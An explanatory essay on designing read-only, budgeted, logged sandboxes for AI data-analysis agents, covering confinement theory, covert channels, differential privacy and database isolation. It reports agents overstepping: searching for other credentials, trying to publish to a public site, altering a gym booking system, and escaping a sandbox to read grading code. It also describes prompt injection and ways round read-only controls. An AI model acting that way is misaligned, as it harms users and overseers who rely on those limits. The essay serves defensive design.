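# Read-only, budgeted and logged sandboxes for open-ended AI analysis: what they contain and what they do not

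## What a read-only AI sandbox is and what it is meant to prevent

A read-only AI sandbox is a computing environment in which an AI agent can study an organisation's data but cannot change the live systems the data come from. The agent is a language model run in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. It may write and run any code and pursue any hypothesis inside the sandbox. Software outside the agent isolates it from other computers, gives it read-only access to data, sets a budget of money and time, and logs every step.

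Organisations want this arrangement because much useful analysis is exploratory, meaning that the analyst chooses the questions and methods along the way. Agents already do such work on real data. *DataWeave* (2026) describes a system in professional newsroom use that runs read-only queries on public datasets as journalists refine their questions. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI employees use to explore a platform of 70,000 datasets. This freedom to explore is hazardous in production (the live systems and data that an organisation and its customers depend on), where one mistaken command can delete records or stop a service.

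Suppose a retailer with 8 million customers sees its refunds rise in October, and a manager asks an agent why. The company gives the agent a read-only copy of the sales database, Python and some scratch space, which is disposable storage where it may write freely. Code in the sandbox cannot make outbound network connections. The run is limited to 20 dollars and 30 minutes, and a log records it.

### How the agent works

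*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in which Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works. The software around the model assembles a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. If the model replies with a tool call, such as a query, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message for the user and no further tool call.

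The model only produces text, and other software must act on that text before anything happens to a file or a database. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, call this software the harness and include tools, sandboxes, permission boundaries and feedback channels in it. They argue for letting the model work in code as well as prose, because a computer can execute code, people can inspect it, and it preserves the state of the work between steps. A harness can treat each piece of code as a proposal and decide separately whether to run it, as in *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026). The four restraints apply between the proposal and its effect.

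### One run of the refund analysis

With invented figures, the retailer's run might go like this:

1. The agent lists the tables in the database and finds orders, products, suppliers and refunds.
2. It reads twenty rows of the refunds table. Each refund has a reason code and a free-text comment from the customer.
3. It counts refunds by the month of the order. September's orders led to 41,000 refunds and October's to 57,400, while orders barely grew, from 1.02 to 1.03 million. Higher sales cannot explain the rise.
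4. It splits the refunds by product category. Shoes went from 6,000 to 19,600, which accounts for 13,600 of the 16,400 extra refunds.
5. The suppliers table shows a new shoe supplier whose deliveries began in early October. The agent writes down a hypothesis: the new supplier's shoes are faulty.
6. It compares the suppliers. Customers returned 12.4 per cent of the new supplier's shoes and 12.2 per cent of all other shoes. The agent drops the hypothesis.
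7. It splits the shoe refunds by day and by reason code. The rise begins with orders placed on 7 October, and nearly all of it has the code "wrong size".
8. It searches the products table for changes on that date and finds a new size chart. Its query linking refunds to size charts returns more shoe refunds than step 4 did, because the query counts some of them twice. The agent rewrites it.
9. The corrected query shows that in October customers returned 3.8 per cent of shoes ordered under the old chart and 14.3 per cent of those ordered under the new one. In Python the agent repeats the comparison for each shoe model separately, in case the mix of models had changed, and the difference remains.
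10. It writes a one-page report that names the size chart as the likely cause, and stops after 11 minutes and 3 dollars.

A colleague of the manager then checks the report, and the web team restores the old chart. In this step, called promotion, people rather than the agent review a finding or a piece of code from the sandbox and use it to change production.

### Why nobody can script the steps or approve them one by one

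Most companies already have a fixed reporting pipeline, a program that runs the same queries in the same order every night or every month. Engineers can read, test and approve it once. The retailer's pipeline might well have reported that shoe refunds had tripled, but it would not have compared size charts, because nobody had a reason to until step 7.

*Building effective agents*, by Claude developer Anthropic, makes the same distinction in more general terms. It uses "workflow" for a system that follows predefined code paths and "agent" for one in which the model directs its own process, and it recommends agents for problems whose number of steps is hard or impossible to predict. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber-security agencies in five countries, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive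 tasks, which may carry lower risk. OpenAI's data team uses both approaches. It packages recurring analyses, such as weekly business reports, into reusable instructions, but for open questions Xu and colleagues found that highly prescriptive prompts made the results worse and often pushed the agent down incorrect paths.

AI agents can spend most of their database queries exploring the data rather than attempting the whole task. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) recorded 44 runs in which OpenAI's o3 model had to combine information from two databases. The model made an average of 12.67 queries per run, of which only 1.26 attempted the whole task. The others explored tables and columns or tried out part of an answer. Those tasks had known answers and o3 is a 2025 model, so the count doesn't indicate how long an open-ended run would be today, but the pattern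 recurs in other systems. In *DataSTORM* (2026), a planning agent bases each new layer of questions on the findings from the previous layer. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) gives the example of an agent that guesses how a database represents late deliveries, tests the guess and looks for a better table if the result shows nothing unusual. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the most open-ended setup of these, giving agents a database and the name of a person or company in it, but no question and no limit on the number of steps.

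A person could still approve each query as it comes up, but the evidence on how well people do this is discouraging. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most are probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor slip one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped it in 13.6 per cent of cases. That rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

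The exact figures may not apply to a company's analysts, because Anthropic was comparing manual approval with an automated check that it sells, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Human attention may be better spent on reviewing plans than single steps, since users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents and 3 per cent of the single steps, according to the same source.

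### Four restraints on effects, none on reasoning

The alternative is to limit in advance what the agent can affect, without supervising how it reasons. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the approach this way: "Rather than supervising what the agent does, we supervise what it's able to do". When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84 per cent because most actions inside the sandbox no longer needed approval.

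A second advantage of the principle is that a boundary does not depend on anyone recognising a bad instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a task that included sending secret credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the transfer in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the legitimate user, so the model had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment, such as blocking the outgoing message, would have stopped the transfer.

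**Isolation** uses a container, a virtual machine or similar technology to separate the agent's code from every other computer. It is meant to stop the code from damaging other systems or sending data to outsiders. The retailer permits no outside services, though some organisations allow a few through an allowlist. The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox, and the harness sends it query results in the prompt. Unless the retailer hosts the model, the model's provider receives whatever the agent reads.

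**Read-only access** is permission to retrieve data but not to change data, settings or code. It is meant to prevent deletion and corruption, and database permissions can enforce it whatever code the agent writes. Anthropic says that an organisation can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production. The retailer also gives the agent a copy of the database, so that a slow query cannot delay the shop's own transactions.

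**A budget** caps money, time, computation, steps or queries to keep a run from continuing indefinitely. The agent in *LongDA* (2026), for example, stops when it finishes or reaches a fixed number of steps. Token use can grow faster than the number of steps because the harness sends the whole history to the model each time. If every step adds *k* tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), *n* steps send *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 2,000 tokens a step, ten steps send 110,000 tokens and a hundred steps send 10.1 million. Bolin notes that reusing earlier computation makes the model's work grow roughly linearly, as long as the start of the prompt stays the same.

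**The log** is a record, kept outside the sandbox, of the agent's prompts, written reasoning, code, queries, results and outputs. It addresses what Jin and colleagues call repudiation, where nobody can determine which action caused a failure. At the retailer, the log preserves the supplier hypothesis and the double-counting query even if the report mentions neither. *DA-Studio* (2026) shows users this kind of trace during the analysis. A log can help stop a harmful action only if somebody reads it in time and can intervene, so the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends combining logs with live monitoring, alerts and a means of halting the agent.

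### Four sources of harm

An agent can do damage for different reasons, and the reason affects how hard it will try to get around a restriction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four reasons, with examples from the company's incident log.

The simplest problem is *honest error*, where the agent misunderstands its situation, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The double count in step 8 is one example. It came from a faulty join between tables, which Xu and colleagues warn can invalidate a result without any visible sign.

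*Prompt injection* happens when the agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. The retailer's 8 million customers wrote the comments in the refunds table, and any of them could have included a sentence addressed to an AI system. The software developer Simon Willison distinguishes this problem from accidental damage and worries about it more because it involves an attacker.

A model is *working around obstacles* when it pursues its assigned task in ways the user would not have approved. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. In one case, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, reported with the August 2026 data on approvals, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026)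 relays an ABC News report of a consumer assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. Such cases are hard to catch by reading the agent's reasoning, because it need not look hostile.

*Aims of its own* describes a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Anthropic reported no such case in practice when it published its list, though it tests each new model for the possibility. A single action often doesn't show which of the last two sources caused it. An agent that looks for a way out of the sandbox may be trying to get a missing file for the refund analysis, or it may be pursuing some other goal.

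### Which harms the restraints reach

The marks below follow from the definitions as applied to the retailer's set-up, assuming every restraint works as designed. "Limited" means the harm can occur, but only up to a certain size. "Only recorded" means it can occur in full and leaves a trace in the log.

| Harm | Isolation | Read-only access | Budget | Log | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
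| Changing or deleting production data | Limited | Prevented | Untouched | Only recorded | **Prevented** |
| Changing other live systems, such as email or the website | Prevented | Untouched | Untouched | Only recorded | **Prevented** |
| Sending customer data over the network to an address in the agent's code | Prevented | Untouched | Untouched | Only recorded | **Prevented** |
| Runaway cost | Untouched | Untouched | Limited | Only recorded | **Limited** |
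| Reading personal data that the question does not require | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Only recorded | **Only recorded** |
| Personal data in the report | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Only recorded | **Only recorded** |
| A false finding in the report | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Only recorded | **Only recorded** |
| A bad decision by people who trust the report | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | **Untouched** |

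Isolation limits the harm in the top row but does not prevent it, because it closes every route to production except the database connection, which read-only access has to secure. If the retailer allowed access to even one outside service, the mark for sending data out would change from "prevented" to "limited". The budget does not protect privacy, since a single query that uses little of it can read the records of all 8 million customers within the first minute.

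The report is a legitimate channel, meaning an output that the sandbox is meant to release, and it can contain a customer's address or a wrong conclusion as easily as a right one. These harms are part of the residual risk, the harm that remains possible when every restraint works as designed or when one of them fails. The source of the harm matters most when a restraint fails. An agent that has made an honest error does not look for a gap in the isolation, so an ordinary barrier is usually enough. An agent can start looking for one because of an injected instruction, an obstacle to its task or an aim of its own, and the barrier then has to withstand whatever the model can do.

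## What the theory of confinement allows and rules out

In computer security, confinement means running an untrusted program so that it cannot pass on the data it works with. The definition comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program may do its job badly, or it may leak the data to the program's owner. Unlike bad work, which leaves the customer with wrong results as evidence, a leak generally leaves no sign.

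Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but he had some hope of preventing leaks. He defined a confined program as one that cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. Confinement therefore does not stop a program from returning a false finding, or a caller from misusing a true one.

### Lampson's rules and his three kinds of channel

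A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. Lampson found that a program meeting this condition is confined if it also calls no other program, a rule he named total isolation. He thought the rule "quite impractical", because even reading from a disk involves the operating system. He replaced it with transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. With an AI agent, the customer has to trust the harness, the database server, the sandbox software and any outside company that hosts the model.

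Trusted software can still leak information without anyone intending it. Lampson sorted the possible routes into three kinds, each shown here with a counterpart for an AI agent.

| Channel | Lampson's example | Counterpart for an agent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the program writes and its owner reads later | Scratch space that another program can read | Separate or wipe the storage |
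| Legitimate | The bill that goes to the program's owner | The report | Let the caller determine the content, or restrict the form |
| Covert | The program's effect on the load of a shared computer | The same | Make the load follow the caller's specification, or limit how much it can convey |

Letting the caller determine the content works for a bill, because the caller can calculate the price from published terms. Restricting the bill's form is less strict and reduces what it can convey to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero. Neither remedy suits an exploratory report very well, partly because a manager who could determine the report's content in advance would not need the agent.

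Covert channels are harder to close. Lampson warned that closing them might take a lot of resources, and suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage could limit their capacity instead, which would take fewer. Steven Lipner examined the problem two years later and, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson also doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and his own list contained only the leaks he had been able to think of.

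*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software that works properly, so fixing bugs does not necessarily remove it. It also notes that a malicious user with clearance to see secrets does not need covert channels to leak them. An agent that reads customer records and writes a report is in much the same position. Unless someone inspects the report closely, its text is the easiest way for those records to leak.

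### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stricter and more exact condition, called noninterference. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other part later sees. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* presents the formal version, which compares two histories of the same system. A group of users *G* does not interfere with a group *G′* if, for every sequence of commands *w* and every user *v* in *G′*,

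out(*w*, *v*) = out(purge(*w*, *G*), *v*)

Here out(*w*, *v*) is what user *v* sees after the commands in *w*, and purge(*w*, *G*) is *w* with every command from *G* deleted. The users in *G′* must be unable to tell whether *G* issued any commands.

A read-only sandbox can come close to meeting this condition in one direction. Let *G* be the agent and *G′* the people who use the retailer's website. If the agent works on a separate copy of the database, deleting all its commands from the history changes nothing that shoppers see, until promotion deliberately ends the separation. Without the copy, a slow query could break the condition even though the agent changes no data.

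A useful agent cannot satisfy the condition in the other direction. Let *G* be the customers whose orders and comments fill the database, and *G′* the manager who reads the report. The formula then requires the report to be the same whether the database is full or empty, so only an agent that ignores the data could satisfy it.

The retailer can still impose noninterference on part of the data. If it removes the name field before making the copy, no change to that field can alter the report. But the free-text comments may still contain names, and a purchase history can single out a customer without a name.

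### How much a one-page report can hold

Some information has to get out, and the amount that could get out is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter, because a reader can largely predict each letter from those before it.

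A one-page report of 3,600 characters can therefore hold up to about 3,600 bits. Identifying one customer among 8 million takes log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 22.9 bits, or 23 in whole bits, so the report has room for about 156 identities. An ideal code could fit about 217, because it would not have to record the customers' order.

These figures apply to text that reads like ordinary English. The same page could hold a plain table of 450 seven-digit customer numbers, each followed by a space, but a reviewer would probably notice it.

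By this calculation, no agent, however capable, could smuggle out even one yes-or-no fact about each of 8 million customers in a single page of ordinary prose, if the facts are unpredictable. Those facts would amount to 8 million bits and need more than 2,200 one-page reports. The limit applies to each report, though, and a year of daily reports would have room for almost 57,000 identities.

The maximum rate at which a model could leak data is much less informative about what agents actually do. A model might be unable to hide data in fluent prose at anything near that rate, and somebody outside would have to know how to decode it. The number of bits also doesn't measure harm, since a single bit can reveal whether a particular person bought a pregnancy test.

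A stricter output format reduces how much information the agent's answer can carry. If the agent could only choose one of 20 listed causes for the refunds, its answer would carry at most 4.3 bits, too few to identify a single customer. But the agent could then report the new size chart as the cause only if somebody had already listed it, and the arrangement would be close to the fixed reporting pipeline that the agent was meant to improve on.

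### Why totals and averages can reveal individuals

A company might decide to release only aggregates, such as counts and averages over many customers. That blocks the direct publication of names, but someone can combine aggregates to learn about one person. Suppose a report gives these two figures for one town:

- 214 customers returned maternity clothes.
- 213 customers returned maternity clothes, excluding anyone who opened an account on 3 March.

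A reader who knows that a neighbour was the only customer in town to open an account that day now knows that she returned maternity clothes. A rule against reporting on small groups would not prevent this, because both groups are large. An agent could accidentally reveal such details by reporting a total before and after removing an odd record.

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a far more general result. Suppose each of *n* people has a secret yes or no. An attacker can ask how many people in any group have a yes, and each answer may be wrong by up to *E*. After asking about every possible group, the attacker picks any list of secrets that fits every answer to within *E*.

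That list must be nearly right, with at most 4*E* mistakes. Among the people it wrongly marks as yes, the true count of yeses is zero, while the count according to the list is the size of the group. Both counts lie within *E* of the answer the attacker received, so the group has at most 2*E* members. By the same argument, at most 2*E* people are wrongly marked as no.

Asking about every possible group soon becomes impossible as *n* grows, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that a feasible number of random questions reveals almost all the secrets if the errors are much smaller than √*n*. For 8 million customers, √*n* is about 2,800, so small random errors would not protect the database from somebody who could keep asking questions. A single page cannot hold enough answers for such an attack, but the maternity example needs only two answers.

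### What differential privacy adds and costs

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much any one person's records can influence what comes out. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it at level *ε* if, for any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's records, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

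At *ε* = 0.1, including one customer's records makes any outcome at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. At *ε* = 0, the output cannot depend on the data at all, which is the noninterference condition again and makes the report useless. Differential privacy in effect relaxes that condition by a measured amount.

The usual method for counts is to add random noise. For a count of customers at *ε* = 0.1, a standard choice of noise has a standard deviation of about 14. That would hardly matter to a count in the tens of thousands, but it would swamp a comparison based on 20 customers and hide the difference between counts of 214 and 213.

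The guarantee of differential privacy covers anything later computed from the noisy answers, so an agent that saw only those answers could not undo the protection, whatever its abilities or aims. But it also could not read the customers' comments, which often give analysts ideas. If the agent instead reads the original records and writes free prose, adding noise to the figures in its report does not make the whole procedure differentially private.

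Repeated questions use up the protection, because their values of *ε* add up under the simplest accounting. A total allowance of 1 covers ten counts with noise of about 14 each, or a hundred with noise of about 141 each. This is awkward for exploratory analysis, in which most queries lead nowhere. A query that the agent gets wrong and has to repeat uses as much of the allowance as a useful one.

### Arguments about confining a very capable AI

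Writers on advanced AI have worried less about leaked data than about an AI's influence on the people who read its output. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, and concludes that even such a narrow system is hard to control. A sandboxed agent whose only released output is a report is much like an Oracle.

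Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, argued that most Oracles would be motivated to gain more control over the world by manipulating users through their answers. An Oracle has a reason to shape the reader's behaviour if its goal depends on what happens after someone reads its answer, but not if its goal is only to answer accurately. Isolating an Oracle does not show a company which kind of goal it has, because either kind would produce a plausible report.

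*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) cites an experiment on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI, and other people played gatekeepers who stood to lose money if they let him out. He persuaded some of them, and others later replicated the result. These were conversations between people, so they are weak evidence about a one-way report from a language model, but they show that a gatekeeper's firm intention to refuse is not a reliable barrier.

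Babcock and colleagues were mainly concerned with testing an AI whose abilities and motives nobody yet understands. They pointed out that the tests needed to find out whether such an AI is safe to test might themselves be unsafe. Their example is an AI trained to score highly in a video game. Even without any hostility, it might exploit faults in the game, and then in the computer running it, because doing so raised its score.

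The paper sets six requirements for a container:

- It has no unintended inputs or outputs.
- The AI cannot alter the logs.
- Automatic checks can shut the AI down, and it cannot remove them.
- Researchers can repeat a run with the same inputs and get the same result.
- They can restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards.
- Separate experiments cannot communicate with one another.

The retailer's isolation and external log address some of these. Repeating a run exactly may be difficult if another company hosts the model and can change it. A copy of the log would let people inspect what happened, but not necessarily reproduce it.

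Babcock and colleagues reviewed safe programming languages, physical disconnection, operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines, and judged none of them sufficient alone. They recommended overlapping layers, with detection systems that could stop an AI that had broken through one layer before it reached the next.

They also sorted measures by how burdensome they are. A light measure is about as much of a burden as using a software library, a medium one noticeably reduces performance or ease of development, and a heavy one severely limits the AI's usefulness, for example by letting it answer only a few multiple-choice questions. In 2016 they thought light measures were enough for the research of the time, but probably not for an AI that had shown it could improve itself.

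Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) continued this work. In *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) reviewed both papers and described containment as an attempt to prevent, detect or otherwise control what passes between an AI and people. They objected that the language for discussing containment was not yet developed enough for practical use. This objection has some force when an AI's abilities are unknown, but less when a company can list an agent's network connections and database permissions.

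### Does undecidability rule containment out?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, made the most sweeping claim against confinement. They argued that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible because of limits inherent in computing. Alfonseca and colleagues' 2016 preprint had said the same of containment without the word "total". The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. It runs as follows:

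1. Suppose there is a checker that always finishes and correctly determines whether any given program will harm people.
2. Take any program *T*. Write a new program that runs *T* in isolation and then performs a harmful act.
3. The new program does harm only if *T* stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful act.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops.
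5. The checker would work for every *T*, which contradicts Turing's result. No such checker can exist.

The proof is sound, but a sandbox does not need a program that checks for harm. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A sandbox is much cruder because it refuses every outbound connection, including harmless ones, without predicting what any program will do.

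The proof assumes that *T* can harm nobody while it runs in isolation, and it treats harm as an explicit operation. If software outside the program blocks that operation every time, the new program in step 2 is harmless whether or not *T* stops. Lampson had already implied this by observing that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not a property of the program. A time limit simplifies the problem further. No method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but running a program for 30 minutes shows whether it stops within that time.

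*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers reason about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. That reply does not help with the agents discussed here, which may write and run any code, so the case against the theorem has to rest on their permissions. CSER's reply is more useful at promotion, where a company can refuse complicated code and accept only a short query that a reviewer can check.

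A permission system can block a network connection, but it cannot reliably determine whether a paragraph will lead a manager to a harmful decision. The sandbox software may also contain faults that allow operations it is supposed to refuse. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checking is possible, with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". CSER warns that complex programs can still have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice.

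### What theory leaves to measurement

Theory can establish that a channel exists and sometimes how much data it could carry, but not how often anyone uses it. That depends on the model, the task and the people who write the text the agent reads. The cause of a leak also affects how easy it is to find. An agent that includes a customer's address by mistake will probably write it in plain words, but an attacker who plants an instruction in a comment may want the address disguised, and so might an agent with its own aims. Searching finished reports for names and addresses would therefore give a fair count of careless leaks, but a low count would be much weaker evidence against deliberate ones.

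## How such sandboxes are built, from published designs

In the refund analysis, the agent writes a query for a customer's record, the harness runs it, a program outside the sandbox may supply the password, and the database accepts or refuses it. A builder has to choose a restraint for each stage, and these restraints are quite different across published designs.

### Where the code runs

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation technologies differ mainly in which kernel handles these requests and how much of that kernel the program can reach.

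A restricted interpreter runs code in an ordinary process but limits which features of the programming language it can use. QDash's *Sandboxed Python Execution* describes one in which a language model writes Python to analyse chip calibration data. Before any code runs, QDash parses it and checks every element for forbidden operations. The code can import only a short list of modules, mostly for numerical work and charts, and cannot call the built-in functions that open files or run further code. The code has no network access and never queries a database, because other tools fetch the data and pass them in.

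This approach takes almost no time to start, but the code runs in the same process as the server that handles users' requests. QDash therefore sets no memory cap, because a cap would restrict the server too. Its five-second time limit works only on Unix-like systems. Safety also depends on somebody having anticipated every dangerous operation. The agent can use only approved modules, which is a real limitation in exploratory work.

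A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which presents a system for running agents, notes that a kernel bug in one container therefore affects all of them. gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. It is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and passes only a limited set of requests to the host. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that uses gVisor to keep an agent from reaching other containers even if someone tricks it into running malicious commands.

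A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel and shares only the hardware and the software that manages virtual machines. *Tracekit Box* runs each job in a separate microVM using Firecracker, which emulates only a few devices. The host chooses which channels each machine gets.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that stronger isolation usually requires more start-up time and memory. Their platform at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek therefore offers containers, microVMs and full virtual machines. The figures for start-up time and memory below come from that platform, from the two systems just described, and from *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), which measured containers' memory use.

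| Boundary | What the code shares with the host | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | The process, its memory and the kernel | Little start-up time, but few libraries |
| Container | The kernel | About 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at peak; up to 3,200 containers on one DeepSeek server |
| gVisor | The hardware and a limited part of the kernel | 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection; 20 to 40 per cent overhead on sequential file reads |
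| MicroVM | The hardware and the virtual machine manager | Start-up in the low hundreds of milliseconds; up to 800 microVMs on one DeepSeek server |

These drawbacks matter most to organisations that start very many sandboxes or use a new one for every small step. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs can be excessive for a 50-millisecond Python call, and that gVisor causes compatibility problems for some build tools. The refund agent needs one sandbox for an 11-minute run, so a start-up time of a few hundred milliseconds hardly matters.

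gVisor's slower connections are also negligible beside the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that a model takes to respond, according to *Caging the Agents*. Its slower file reads could be more of a problem for the retailer than for a healthcare assistant, because a data agent spends much of its time reading large files. On these figures, a company that runs a few analyses a day would save very little by choosing a container over a microVM.

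Any sandbox boundary or network filter can fail. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model escaped an insufficiently isolated sandbox during the benchmark's development and read the grading code.

### What read-only means in a database

Several different mechanisms go by the name of read-only access, and some are much easier to get around than others.

The most dependable way to make a sandbox read-only is to withhold permission to write. In a database such as PostgreSQL, the administrator can grant the agent's account the right to read certain tables (SELECT) but no right to insert, update or delete. The database checks these grants on every statement.

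PostgreSQL also has a setting that makes a session read-only, even for an account that could otherwise write. This helps prevent accidental writes, but the account that opened the session can normally change the setting back. An agent trying to get around an obstacle might do this, and the database would process the change like any other command.

Some builders put a filter in front of the database instead. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain*, describe a prototype that turns business questions into dashboards. Its filter removes comments from each query, accepts only a single statement that begins with SELECT or WITH, and rejects known keywords for changing data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is not a full parser for SQL, the agent's query language.

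A SELECT statement can still change data by calling a function stored in the database, and some of these functions run with their owner's permissions rather than the caller's. Suppose the retailer's developers wrote such a function to mark a refund as reviewed and return its number. An agent without write permission could change the refund's status by calling that function in a query. A keyword filter would miss this because the query contains only an unfamiliar function name. The administrator therefore also has to revoke permission to run such functions, which PostgreSQL grants to every account by default.

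For data in files, the operating system can attach a folder as read-only. *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,009 analysis tasks whose environments contain 980 files on average, does this to prevent destructive analysis and to stop agents from getting around a task by changing its data. The second reason also applies to the retailer. If the agent could edit the refunds table, even by accident, its changes might become part of the evidence for its conclusion.

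None of this limits the load of reading. A long query slows other transactions and forces PostgreSQL to keep old versions of changed rows for as long as the query might need them, so a query left running for hours can make a busy database larger and slower.

Tomitsuka and colleagues cap each query at 20 GiB of scanned data but set no limit on the number of queries, so an agent could scan the equivalent of their whole 941 GB warehouse in 44 queries.

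### Which copy of the data the agent reads

Using a copy of the data takes most of that load off the production system and limits the damage if a write gets through. The main choices are a replica (a second server that continually receives changes from the first), a snapshot (a copy frozen at one moment) and a branch.

| Source | Age of the data | Effect of a heavy query on production | What happens to a write |
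|---|---|---|---|
| Live connection | Current | Competes with customers' transactions | Changes production if permissions allow it |
| Replica | Usually seconds | Usually little | The replica refuses it, if set up as read-only |
| Snapshot | Often hours or days | None, once the copy is separate | Changes only the copy |
| Branch | Dates from the moment of branching | Depends on what the system shares | Changes only the branch, until someone merges it |

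A replica suits questions about what is happening now, because last night's snapshot would miss a rise in refunds that began this morning. A snapshot is better for the October question, since a colleague who checks the report can rerun its queries on the same data. On a live database or a replica, the count of October refunds might have changed by then.

A snapshot exposes as much to the agent as production does unless the company removes fields such as names. It is also another copy of 8 million customers' records that the company has to protect and eventually delete.

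*BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated state of a database that users can change independently of its parent, while the system shares as much unchanged data as possible between the two. Many systems do this by copying a piece of data only when someone changes it, so a branch takes up almost no extra storage at first, even for a very large database.

An agent with read-only access to production might use a branch to try changes to the database itself, such as correcting a suspected error throughout a table or adding an index to speed up its queries. The agent can then merge the branch into its parent or drop it. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), which presents a database with built-in branching, lists the other options: restoring a snapshot of the whole database after each failure, copying data into a scratch table and reconciling it by hand, or keeping a record of changes to undo.

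Agents seem to use this facility heavily. At Neon, which provides databases with branching, Liu and colleagues observed that agents created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as people did. Current products may not cope with such use. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) tested Neon, Xata, Tiger, Dolt and PostgreSQL on branching by agents, and none completed the benchmark, even at a modest scale. When the test involved many changes to the database's structure, Neon needed 43 times more storage.

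Few of those demands would have applied to the refund analysis, since a snapshot and some scratch space are enough for reading tables and storing intermediate results. If a company uses branches, it should not let the agent merge them. A merge changes the parent database, so permission to merge gives the agent write access to production.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

The database also has to identify the account behind each query. The retailer can create an account for the agent or let the agent use the permissions of the person who asked the question.

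OpenAI's data agent uses the permissions of the employee who is asking. Xu and colleagues describe its access as strictly pass-through, meaning that employees can query only the tables they already have permission to open. If the agent instead used a shared account that could read the payroll, any employee who could question it could find out a director's salary.

Inherited permissions have a drawback too, because people usually have access to far more than one question requires. A finance director who asked about refunds would also give the agent access to payroll, and perhaps the right to change records. An attacker could then exploit that access by hiding an instruction in a customer comment.

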